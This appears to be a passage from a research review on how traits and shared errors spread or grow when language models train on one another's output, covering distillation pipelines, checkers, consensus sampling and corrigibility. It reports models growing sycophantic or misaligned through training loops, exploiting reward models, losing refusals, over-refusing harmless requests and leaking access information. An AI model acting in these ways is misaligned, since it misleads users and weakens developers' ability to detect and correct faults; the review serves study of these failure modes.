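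Each cycle started from the latest model and also used it as the reference. The penalty for moving away from the reference therefore applied only to changes within that cycle, not to the total distance from the initial model.

A simple calculation shows why this can make a trait grow. Let *b* be how much more strongly the latest model shows the trait than the initial model does. Suppose that one cycle of training moves a model by a fraction *k* of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. That difference is *b*, so:

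**continuing from the latest model: *b*(next) = *b* + *kb* = (1 + *k*)*b***

**restarting from the initial model: *b*(next) = *kb***

If *k* is 0.3, a trait that starts 10 points above the initial model's level ends 37 points above it after five cycles of continual training, but only 0.02 points above it with restarts. With restarts, a trait can grow only if *k* is greater than 1, which would mean the student overshoots its teacher.

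The experiments broadly fit this account. With continual training, luckiness and bliss started near the initial model's level and then rose, sometimes to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, while misalignment barely grew. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for such growth because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers.

When each cycle restarted from the initial model, growth mostly disappeared. It occurred in only one configuration, with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and stopped after the second cycle. So the developer's choice of which model to start each cycle from can matter more than the content of the training data. But restarting discards useful improvements stored only in the weights.

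Qwen3-4B showed no significant growth when it kept training on its own documents without restarting, so continuing from the latest model was not enough on its own to make the trait grow. Imitation pulls a model towards the level of a trait in its training data, and there is little reason to expect the trait to grow beyond that level. Preference training also pushes the model away from the rejected answers. As long as those answers show less of the trait, this push continues after the model has matched the preferred answers. Ren and colleagues also used preference training in their experiment with Llama 2, in which answers grew longer from round to round.

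Loss of coherence offered less protection here too, because GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the "lucky" models as coherent while the trait grew. Their word choice became less predictable rather than more uniform. Their sentences became much shorter, but a developer would have to be looking for that to notice it.

These small experiments used single questions without follow-ups, usually a few hundred training examples, and only the Qwen3 and Llama 3 model families. Roe and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to pretraining or to the larger and more varied datasets that leading developers use. The seed examples also showed traits far more extreme than those a developer would likely introduce by accident.

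### Reports of growth and erosion

Other studies seem to conflict with the finding that imitation rarely amplifies traits. Wang, Wu and colleagues, whom Roe and colleagues cite, found in 2025 that a political bias grew when GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, trained repeatedly on political documents it had written.

One possible explanation is that a political bias can appear in almost every political document, whereas many of the prompts in Roe and colleagues' experiments were about everyday problems that might not bring out a particular trait. Another is that a study with a finer measure could detect growth of less than 15 points.

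The most important difference may be whether the trait matches the learner's existing bias. In a chain of Bayesian learners, a habit fades if the prior opposes it and spreads if the prior favours it. Roe and colleagues implanted unusual personas in models that otherwise showed little sign of most of them, then restarted from the initial model every cycle, so each new student pulled the trait back towards its original level. If GPT-2 already leaned towards the bias that grew, the same pull would have strengthened it. Testing this would require running both kinds of trait through the same loop, with the same model and amount of data.

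Good traits can also fade. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents that train themselves can lose some of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. This is consistent with the finding that traits usually persist or fade, because refusal is a trait that developers add in training. If the tasks an agent creates for itself seldom call for refusal, little in the data maintains the tendency. The broader argument that isolated groups of models must lose their safety training depends on what outside information reaches them.

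Van der Weijden and colleagues saw a milder form of this after one round. Qwen originally declined to name a favourite politician in about 20–25% of answers. Students trained on data from teachers with a favourite politician refused less often, while control students refused about as often as the original model. The training data contained no political content, so a filter for harmful or political text would not have prevented the change.

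### From a single lineage to a group

Roe and colleagues followed one lineage at a time, and Narang and colleagues combined several teachers for one generation. Neither experiment tested a group of models that trains on its combined output for many rounds, but the simple formulas suggest how the training method would affect the result.

Suppose one of four models shows an unwanted trait 20 points more strongly than the initial model, and the other three don't show it at all. The group's average is then 5 points above the initial model. If fresh copies of the initial model imitate the pooled output perfectly, all four end up at 5 and stay there, so the trait spreads to every model but its average strength doesn't increase.

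Now suppose the models continue from their latest versions and learn to prefer the group's pooled answers to the initial model's, again with *k* at 0.3. After five cycles, the average is 18.6, with the original carrier at 33.6 and the other three at 13.6. A trait that only one model had at first would then be strong in all four. If every model had started at 5, all four would be at 18.6.

A consensus rule like Narang and colleagues' could block the trait while only one model has it, since the other three would not support it. It would not block the trait if every model started at 5. Developers would therefore have to apply such a rule from the first round, before training spreads the trait to the whole group.

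Real loops fall between these two cases. In Feng and colleagues' loop, the models keep their weights between rounds but learn by imitating joint answers, which is closer to the document experiments that produced no significant growth. Majority-vote reinforcement learning also keeps the weights, but it makes some answers more likely and others less likely, as preference training does. Its losing answers come from the current models rather than an old one, so this training effect weakens as the models come to agree, though the majority's habit may already have taken over by then.

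## Multi-teacher distillation in the training of released models

Several developers now build a language model by training a group of specialists and distilling them into one student. This resembles one round of an ensemble distillation loop, except that the specialists first learn from outside graders such as software tests. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes such a pipeline in detail and proposes repeating it, with each round's teachers developed from the previous student.

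### How MiMo-V2-Flash learns from its teachers

MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters. After pretraining, its training had three stages:

1. Xiaomi fine-tuned the model on millions of example responses, which the company's own specialised models had written.
2. Reinforcement learning produced separate teachers for areas such as coding, web search, mathematics and safety.
3. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student wrote answers, and the teacher for the relevant area scored each token.

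For each token *y* that the student writes, the training signal is

**log[P(*y*, teacher)/P(*y*, student)] + α × outcome score**

The first term is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it gives a lower one. Raising this term on average lowers the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between student and teacher:

**Σ P(*y*, student) × log[P(*y*, student)/P(*y*, teacher)]**

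"Reverse" means the average runs over the student's text instead of the teacher's. The outcome score, calculated with a method like GRPO, is higher for better answers, such as code that passes its tests. The number α sets this score's weight.

Suppose the student opens 40% of its answers with praise for the user, and the teacher would do so in 10%. The first term for praise is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39, so training makes the student praise less. If both do it 40% of the time, the term is zero. Distillation therefore does not discourage a habit that the teacher and student share to the same degree, and only the outcome score can change it.

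How far the score can change it depends on α. If we treat a whole answer as a single choice, the ideal student gives each answer a probability proportional to

**P(answer, teacher) × exp(α × outcome score)**

Suppose the teacher gives a flawed answer 80% of the time and a sound one 20%, and the grader scores the sound answer one point higher. The student gives the flawed answer 80% of the time if α is 0, 60% if α is 1 and 35% if α is 2. If the grader gives both answers the same score, the student gives the flawed answer 80% of the time for any α.

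### What the student gains and loses

Xiaomi compared the student before and after distillation with the best available teacher on 12 tests. These are half of them:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
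| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

On the two Arena-Hard tests, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, and its creative writing was worse afterward. The student finished above the best teacher on eight of the 12 tests, but in web search it closed only about a third of the gap with the best teacher. Xiaomi's statement that the method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains" overstates these results.

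Copying becomes harder when the teachers have moved far from the model they started as. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists from one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and distilled them back into it. A basic version of the method recovered only 30% of the specialists' average gain, and the student's score on business tasks that required tools fell from 72.9 to 69.3. An improved version recovered 97%. It first averaged the weights of the student and all six specialists, and it concentrated training on questions that a specialist got right and the student got wrong. Details of the procedure can thus greatly affect how much of a teacher's behaviour, wanted or unwanted, passes to the student.

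### One teacher for each prompt

Other developers have used the same basic design with different numbers of teachers. DeepSeek (2026) distilled more than ten teachers into DeepSeek-V4. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, including separate teachers for safety, human preference and abstention (declining to answer when unsure). Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, one of which covers conversation, instruction following and safety together. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, an "agentic" teacher for reasoning and tool use and an "alignment" teacher for safety, accuracy and helpfulness.

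| Model | Teachers | How teachers share the work | Outcome score during distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | One per area | By subject | Yes, by default |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Weighted sum, meant to favour the relevant teacher | Not in the objective |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | Exactly one per prompt | No |
| Motif 3 | Seven | One per prompt | No |
| Beam | Two | One per answer, chosen at random for some tasks | No |

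DeepSeek's objective is a weighted sum of the reverse KL divergences from the teachers. If the weights sum to one, the ideal student is a weighted geometric mean of the teachers. For example, if two equally weighted teachers give a sound answer 90% and 50% of the time, the student would give it 75% of the time. But DeepSeek intends the student to learn from whichever teacher suits the task, which is closer to sending each prompt to one teacher.

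This kind of routing does not average out private errors. In the first section's example, each model's private error had a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging ten such teachers would cut that to 0.13, but a student that learns mathematics from only one of them inherits the full 0.4 in mathematics.

Routing can still be the better choice, because specialists are not equally good at everything. If the mathematics teacher has a private error of 0.2 and nine other teachers each have one of 0.8, a plain average of all ten has a private error of 0.24, which is worse than the mathematics teacher alone. The shared error of 0.5 remains either way.

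The teachers are likely to share errors. Motif Technologies trained all seven from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, which was also the student's starting point. If that checkpoint flattered users and a teacher's own training did not correct this, distillation would leave the flattery in place. Beam's two teachers also start from one checkpoint, and about 58% of the alignment teacher's fine-tuning examples come from data shared with the agentic teacher. The subliminal-learning experiments showed that a common origin also makes it easier for traits to pass from teacher to student through unrelated text.

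Routing also doesn't confine a habit to the area where a model learned it. When Reflection AI trained the alignment teacher on tool-use tasks that required follow-up questions, the teacher began to ask unnecessary ones in ordinary conversation. The company had to add two graders that penalised this and similar habits.

They also worried about the opposite problem, in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on how a prompt looks. To test for this, they put hard reasoning problems in conversational prompts. The model reasoned about as well as before. But it sometimes ignored small changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to show the alignment teacher's behaviour. A model that behaves well in conversational safety tests might therefore behave differently in long technical tasks.

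Some pipelines include an older version of the student among the teachers. According to Liang and colleagues, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier checkpoint as the teacher in areas that no specialist covers, so that the student does not forget what it knew. In their own method, a frozen copy of the averaged starting model plays a similar role. They say it is there to limit drift, not to supply correct answers. It would preserve an inherited fault as effectively as a skill.

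### What grounds each skill

In every one of these pipelines, information from outside the group enters mainly while the teachers are training. Its quality varies by skill. For MiMo-V2-Flash, the graders were:

| Skill | What graded the answers |
|---|---|
| Repairing software | Tests that run the code, on tasks that include real GitHub issues |
| Mathematics and logic | Programs and a language model, using known solutions |
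| Web search | Known answers, fixed when the question was built |
| Web design | A vision model that watches a recording of the finished page |
| Helpfulness and safety | A language model, using written rubrics and reference answers |

The result of running code against a test does not depend on any model's judgment, although a badly written test can still pass bad code. For helpfulness and safety, the outside information comes from a rubric, and a language model decides whether an answer satisfies it. That judge may favour models that make the same mistakes it does, as the research on panels of judges found.

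For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek goes further and trains the same network to write answers and grade them against a rubric, with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring very robust, because the judge can use the model's full reasoning ability. But the writer and the judge also have the same blind spots, so the rubric and the few human annotations must catch any fault the model doesn't recognise. Liang and colleagues' evaluation has a milder version of this problem, since a Qwen model judged responses from a student built from a Qwen model.

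Reflection AI relied more on people. Every two weeks it collected human judgements of answers from the latest checkpoints on 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers, and used the judgements to recalibrate the language model that supplied the rewards. The company distrusted a fixed judge because, under its first training recipe, the model improved early and then collapsed as it exploited the reward model. Under the later recipe, the model kept improving, and its predicted win rate of 56.5% over a rival model, GLM-5.2, almost exactly matched the 56.3% that human raters gave it.

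The details of a reward can also give a model a value that nobody described as one. Motif Technologies and Reflection AI both reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know an answer. Motif's judge gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.333 for not attempting one and 0 for a wrong one. Ignoring partial answers, guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the model has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Reflection AI gives 0.5 for abstaining, which raises that threshold to one in two. Its model should therefore learn to be more cautious than Motif's, and distillation would then pass that degree of caution on to the student.

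Reflection AI's formula for how behaviours change during reinforcement learning shows what happens to faults that a grader overlooks. Let π be the share of answers that show a behaviour, and let *g* be how much better those answers score than the alternatives, in standard deviations. The log-odds of the behaviour then change at a rate proportional to

***g* × π × (1 − π)**

A behaviour grows if *g* is positive, shrinks if *g* is negative and stays the same if *g* is zero. Using measurements from the start of training, the company could predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

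The formula also implies that very common faults are slow to correct. The product π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a behaviour in half of all answers and about 0.01 for one in 99% of them, so the log-odds change 25 times more slowly in the second case, even if the grader penalises the behaviour equally. Few sound answers are left to reward, as was the case when correct answers had nearly vanished under majority voting.

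### Teachers that reward bad answers

Four of the five pipelines in the table use no outcome score in the distillation stage. Upstage explains that leaving it out lets the student write only one answer per prompt instead of a group, removes the need to tune a weight α, and prevents the student from learning to game a reward. It also considers rewards largely redundant at this stage because each specialist has already learned from them. It accepts that the student then has little chance of surpassing its teachers.

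The argument depends on the teacher's probabilities being a reliable guide to quality, and sometimes they are not. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared a successful case with one that failed. The students were small models learning mathematics, and there was no outcome reward. The figures come from three years of AIME problems:

| | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive answers |
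|---|---|---|---|
| Successful case: student before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Successful case: student after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Failed case: teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Failed case: student before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Failed case: student after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

In the failed case, the teacher's answers were almost never overlong or repetitive, but its student's answers constantly were. The training loss fell smoothly in both cases, so a developer watching it would have seen nothing wrong. When Cui and colleagues ranked the original student's answers by the teacher's scores, the overlong and repetitive ones ranked highest. After training, the student distinguished the teacher's highest-scored answers from its lowest-scored ones far more sharply than before, which shows that it had accurately learned the teacher's bad preferences.

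A teacher that writes well can still give poor scores, because it has to score text that it would never have written. Suppose the student has repeated a sentence several times. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the teacher gives another repetition a probability of 95%. If the student's own probability is 80%, training makes it more likely to repeat the sentence again. This is only a possible mechanism, but the same problem could affect values. A teacher that never flatters anyone might still give high scores to the rest of a flattering answer once the student has begun it. Testing the teacher's own answers would not reveal this.

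Cui and colleagues found two partial remedies. Excluding answers that reached the length limit from training raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points with the same teacher. Fine-tuning the student first also helped, because it then produced fewer bad answers for the teacher to reward. Neither remedy checks whether an answer is correct. Filtering by an outcome reward would go further, and Xiaomi's outcome score is a step in that direction because it penalizes failed attempts even if the teacher rewards them. But a length limit would not filter out flattery, and an outcome reward would do so only if the grader detected it.

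In the successful cases, distillation made correct answers more frequent without adding new ones. Cui and colleagues gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts at AIME problems that only the distilled student had seemed able to solve. After checking the solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. If the same held for behaviour, a student that never corrected its users would give the teacher no corrections to reinforce. This limit may be weaker in DeepSeek-V4, Solar Open 2 and Beam, whose students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, including those they didn't write. The students in Cui and colleagues' study, like Motif 3, learned only from the tokens they wrote.

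### When students become the next teachers

Xiaomi suggests that distilled students could "re-enter the specialized RL stage to produce stronger teachers", which would then train better students in a repeating cycle. It lists scaling up this cycle as future work. DeepSeek, Upstage, Motif Technologies and Reflection AI each describe a pipeline that runs once, from specialists to a single student.

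Parts of a loop already exist, however. Xiaomi's specialised models wrote the responses for the first stage of MiMo-V2-Flash's training. Reflection AI often fine-tuned Beam's alignment teacher on answers from older checkpoints, and one of those checkpoints supplied the examples that taught the teacher when to say it didn't know something. Earlier models therefore help shape the starting point of later ones, though nobody has called this a round.

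A full cycle would differ from the loops in earlier sections because every new teacher would start from the same student. Suppose only the safety teacher has some bad habit, and the student learns it. In the next cycle, the coding, mathematics and search teachers all start from that student, so the habit spreads to all of them after a single round, without any voting or averaging.

Whether a shared flaw then grows, persists or fades depends on the graders. Suppose 20% of the student's answers are flattering, distillation copies this perfectly, and the judge scores flattery slightly higher, so that each cycle of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.2. The share rises to 38% after five cycles and 61% after ten. If the judge is neutral, it stays at 20%. Meanwhile, software tests would keep removing coding errors, so the model could look better in every cycle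 while becoming more flattering. A judge that slightly but consistently penalised flattery would gradually remove it.

### What developers disclose about values

The most informative figures come from Reflection AI, which measured how often the model refused or steered away from harmful requests (the refusal rate) and how often it complied with harmless ones (the compliance rate). During the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, the refusal rate rose by 8.3% in relative terms and the compliance rate fell by 10.5%. During distillation, the refusal rate then fell by 4.4% and the compliance rate rose by 9.9%. The company saw the same pattern across its training iterations. The student ended up somewhat better at refusing harmful requests than the model had been before reinforcement learning, and about as willing to help with harmless ones.

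Distillation thus removed much of the teacher's excessive caution and some of its justified caution, even though the alignment teacher supervised all of the safety prompts. This is possibly because the student also learned from the agentic teacher, whose influence may have spread to those prompts. Whatever the cause, testing a safety teacher does not establish how safe its student will be.

The alignment teacher's size also mattered. In an early version, Reflection AI enlarged it from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the training recipe. Unnecessary refusals fell by almost half, while the score on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

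The other developers disclose less. Xiaomi trained a teacher for safety, but none of the 12 tests in its comparison of student and teachers measures safety. Motif 3's main results table has no safety test either, although safety is part of one teacher's training. Upstage reports a blind comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation, in which Solar Open 2 had its largest leads in alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes these leads to cultural knowledge, such as knowing which perspective a contested Korean issue deserves. A model could therefore win this comparison by matching Korean norms better, even if it had no fewer faults by a universal standard.

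Refusing harmful requests is also only a small part of what a developer might mean by good values. To find out whether distillation preserves a shared fault, such as flattery, a developer would need to test for it in the common starting model, each teacher and the finished student. None of these comparisons of teachers and students does this. The tests would take little compute compared with training the models, since the developers already have all the checkpoints.

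## Which outside information can correct a shared error

A loop can have a strong anchor for coding and almost none for flattery. Four questions help to judge whether a source of information could correct a shared error:

1. Does it come from outside the group? Anything the members produce can repeat their error.
2. Are its errors independent of the group's? In the first section's formula, the long-run error is *c* + *d*/*w*, so the anchor passes on its own error, *c*.
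3. Does it cover the behaviour at issue? If not, its weight *w* for that behaviour is zero.
4. Does it keep enough weight in every round? With a learner bias *d* of 0.02, halving *w* from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the bias's contribution from 0.2 to 0.4.

The earlier cases had very different anchors:

| Case | Aggregation rule | What persisted or grew | Outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Bayesian learners | None (one teacher each) | The learners' shared prior | None, or observations of the world |
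| Learners with several teachers | Pooling | Often the more common habit | None |
| Repeated self-distillation | None, or averaging | Whatever the student learns most easily | Original labels, in some versions |
| Developers training on each other's text | Pooling | Errors in the data they all use | Fresh real text |
| Debate between models | Discussion, then voting | Usually the answer most members started with | None |
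| Majority-vote training | Voting | The leading answer, right or wrong | None, or a program that runs code |
| Inherited traits | None, or a consensus rule | Traits that all the teachers had acquired | None |
| Released models built from specialists | Mostly routing | Probably faults of the common starting model that graders miss | Tests, rubrics and human ratings |

Most of the anchors concern facts, and only the last row includes judgements about how a model should treat people. For values, the candidates compare as follows:

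| Candidate anchor | From outside? | Independent errors? | Covers values? | Keeps its weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human text | Yes, if no model wrote it | Partly, since the models learned from similar text | Only in passing | Yes, if developers fix its share |
| Running code | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Another model as judge | Only if it is not a member | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen earlier copy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
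| Disagreement among members | No | Only for faults that some members lack | Yes | No, it fades as members grow alike |
| Human judgement | Yes | Only if people's views don't follow the models' | Yes | Depends on the budget |

### How accurate a checker must be

A checker decides which of the group's answers enter the training set. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good it has to be when each question has two possible answers and training data are unlimited. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the checker keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the filtered data if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, which means

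***p* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)**

In this idealised theory, a student learns the truth perfectly if *p* is below the threshold and the exact opposite if it is above.

| Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Highest error rate the loop can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 45% | 5% | 90% |

A poor checker can therefore be enough. It can discard most of the right answers, as long as it discards nearly all of the wrong ones.

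The threshold has to be met for the behaviour in question, though, because an average over all questions can hide a failure. Suppose the members agree with mistaken users 80% of the time, and the checker is also biased towards agreement, keeping 90% of the agreeable answers and 60% of the corrections. The threshold for these questions is only 1/(1 + 0.9/0.6), or 40%. Filtering raises the share of agreeable answers in the training data from 80% to 86%, which is worse than no filter, even if the checker is accurate on other questions, such as arithmetic.

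The researchers also trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of matrices. When it listed the 50 answers it rated most probable, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but its top-rated answer was that close for only 19.2%. The network could often produce a good answer without being able to identify it.

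A new network did worse than the original even when trained on 10 million unchecked answers. Filtering the answers with a perfect checker nearly doubled accuracy, while checkers that kept every right answer and about half of the wrong ones produced networks that roughly matched the original. For a model that is wrong 80% of the time, the formula would have required a stricter checker that kept at most a quarter of the wrong answers. The looser checkers probably sufficed because wrong eigenvalues scatter, whereas the formula assumes that wrong answers all err in the same direction. A shared error is closer to the case the formula assumes, so correcting it probably requires the stricter checker.

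A stronger model is not always a better checker. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, choosing training examples with the more capable Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random, while Llama-2's own choices produced a better model than the original. *Beyond Model Collapse* attributes this improvement partly to Llama-2 choosing examples that were easy to learn. The pool also contained articles that the original model had not trained on. Making different errors is therefore not enough for a good checker, which must also be able to tell good answers from bad ones among those written by the particular group of models it checks.

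### Selecting by a measured score

*Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a working system in which an outside grader checks a group of models. Five small models, each from a different developer, write programs for a machine-learning competition task, such as classifying images. The grader runs all five programs on practice data. If the best one beats the previous best, it becomes the starting point for all five models in the next round. The models' weights never change, so this is not distillation, but a distillation loop could choose its training examples in the same way.

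Over 22 competitions of 200 rounds each, the ensemble removed an average of 38.1% of the starting program's error on separate test data, while the average member working alone removed 12.2%. Part of the difference may come from extra attempts, since the ensemble wrote 1,000 programs per competition and each lone model wrote 200. The ensemble was not significantly better than the best lone model. Still, the grader kept failed programs from doing any damage, even though only 38% of the ensemble's programs ran.

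This grader is a strong check on predictive accuracy, because no member wrote the practice data and a program must score higher than the current best to replace it. But the score measures only accuracy, so a program that copied private records into a public file would still win its round if it predicted slightly better than the rest.

A checker can also become less independent with use, because keeping the highest-scoring candidate favours those that were lucky on the test. Suppose four candidates would each answer 70% of all questions correctly, and their measurement errors are independent. The best score on a 16-question test will overstate the winner's accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. With 256 questions, the average overstatement is about 3 points.

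Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and kept a version if it scored higher on a fixed test. The final scores overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of the proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting, so many of the others could score higher by luck.

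The main harm was that the developer misjudged progress. A larger test improved the final instructions for classifying questions but not for school mathematics, and stricter rules for accepting a change did no better over whole runs. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. In a distillation loop, developers would need to set aside questions like these to test values as well as skills.

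Good outside feedback can also fail to cover a behaviour. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants built on three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. The assistants updated their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after feedback on whether they had completed a task, but they received no feedback on safety. In one example, an update that helped with an earlier task led an assistant to disclose unnecessary access information in a later one.

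In all but one comparison, the updated assistants completed more tasks than matching assistants without updates. With every model and type of update, they also had safety failures that the matching assistants avoided. Das and colleagues searched for tasks that would reveal such failures, so the experiment shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The models' weights stayed fixed in this experiment too.

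### Using disagreement among the members

Where no outside check covers a behaviour, disagreement may still expose a fault that only some members have. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that needs no definition of an unsafe answer. The user chooses a number *s*, which is how many of the *k* models they assume to be safe, without knowing which ones. The method then works like this:

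1. A randomly chosen model writes an answer.
2. Every model reports the probability it would have given that answer.
3. The method accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these figures divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again, and after *R* rejections it returns nothing.

The chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models, whatever the other models do. In each attempt, the chance of producing and accepting a given answer equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. That cannot exceed the average over the *s* safest models, so the chance of an unsafe answer in one attempt is at most their average risk. Allowing *R* attempts multiplies this chance by at most *R*.

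Suppose three models choose between one safe and one unsafe answer, and *s* is 2. A sound model gives the unsafe answer 1% of the time and a faulty one gives it 90% of the time:

| Faulty models | Unsafe answers from a random member | Unsafe answers among those that consensus sampling returns |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 31% | 2% |
| Two of three | 60% | 82% |
| Three of three | 90% | 90% |

The method works very well with one faulty model, but with two it does worse than picking a member at random, because the safe answer then looks like the outlier. Setting *s* to 1 would reduce the 82% to 9%, but the method would then reject 89% of the answers it considered, and any single model could block every answer.

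Getting useful answers also requires a safe majority of models that would give similar responses. If two of three models are safe and their output probabilities overlap by 20%, ten attempts could have up to a 35% chance of producing no answer. More attempts make an answer more likely but weaken the safety guarantee. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless models may have almost no overlap on long texts.

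One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it always returned an image within four attempts. This was an easy case, because the source that hid the number gave zero probability to every picture except its own.

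The method adds no outside information, so it cannot find a fault that every member has. Kalai and colleagues apply it to finished models without retraining them. If a loop trained all its members on the accepted answers, they would come to assign similar probabilities, and the method would then accept nearly everything. Keeping some independently built models frozen would preserve disagreement, but only about faults those models lack.

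### When people's views follow the models'

People can judge flattery and deference directly, so they are the obvious outside check on a model's values. But they also talk to the models they judge, so their judgments may not be independent. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues model what happens when people and AI systems each treat the other's opinions as independent evidence.

In their model, many people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with random errors that average zero. A chatbot combines their beliefs and reports the result, and each person adds this report to their own evidence. Let λ₁ be the weight that the chatbot gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the chatbot's. An observation then travels from one person to the chatbot and back to everybody, and they all report it again. Each circuit multiplies its influence by

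**number of people × λ₁ × λ₂**

If this product is 0.5, the repeats add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, so the group counts each observation twice. If the product is above 1, early observations gain influence faster than new ones arrive, and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides push the product above 1, though people may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group.

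Everyone in this model receives fresh, unbiased evidence at every step. It fails as an anchor because its share of the total keeps shrinking.

The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. In one simulation, 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents with opinions on contested topics consulted an authority that had formed its view by reading theirs. After 200 rounds, their opinions about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had moved from two camps to a narrow cluster. The agents were language models instructed how far to trust the authority, so their behaviour is weak evidence about people.

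The researchers also analysed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased. The drops fit the hypothesis but do not show that users adopted false beliefs, and a new version may also change who uses a chatbot and for what.

In a loop that relies on human raters, even a slow drift in their views towards the models' would make them less able to correct a shared error, though they would still look like an outside source. Suppose their judgements have a weight of 0.1 and no error at first, the learner bias is 0.02 and the models' shared error starts at 0.5. If the raters' views stay independent, the error settles at 0.2. If their views move 5% of the way towards the models' in each round, the error falls at first, then climbs back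 to 0.5 after about 37 rounds and keeps growing.

### Whether the models could correct themselves

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) gives a reason to hope that small errors would shrink without anyone having to find them all. He uses "corrigible" broadly to describe a system that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

An ordinary agent with slightly wrong goals would want its successors to share them, whereas a corrigible agent would want its successors to have its overseer's goals. The corrigible agent might misunderstand those goals, but it would know that the overseer wants the misunderstanding reduced. Each generation should then be a little better than the last, so the sequence would converge on good behaviour from a wide range of starting points.

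The argument assumes that the systems start close enough to this state, have an overseer to learn from, and influence how their successors turn out. It also assumes that they can predict when an action would mislead the overseer, which Christiano expects to be fairly easy. Christiano mostly sets aside whether a trained system would keep the disposition in unfamiliar situations, and calls the argument "not at all formal".

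A plain distillation loop meets few of these conditions. Its members answer questions, and a fixed procedure trains the next versions on the answers. A member could act to improve its successor only if the procedure let it flag doubtful examples or request human review. A closed loop would have no human reviewers, and knowing that a member may be wrong does not show in which direction it errs.

The case that outside information can correct a shared error is stronger when an overseer answers the models' questions. A model that asks about unclear cases gets information about the behaviour in doubt, which a fixed test might never cover. But models would have to keep asking after distillation, and repeated self-distillation can make them express less doubt.

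Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that this correction process runs out of evidence too early. Gillen compares it to testing a cargo ship on a lake, where the builder can fix every leak that appears and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Likewise, developers can remove the faults that show up while an AI system has little power, but some faults might appear only once it has done years of research and redesigned itself. The system might not know about these faults either, so even if it were honest it could not report them. Training away a visible symptom could also leave the cause in place and destroy the evidence of it.

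Gillen accepts that each repair improves the odds, but thinks the benefit soon levels off and that the approach is almost certain to fail. Gillen reached that estimate by imagining possible faults in hypothetical designs, and admits that this could exaggerate the risk. The narrower point applies to a loop whether or not the estimate is right. A shared fault that no question or test reveals will not be corrected, even if every member would accept the correction.

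### Whether isolation makes models harmful

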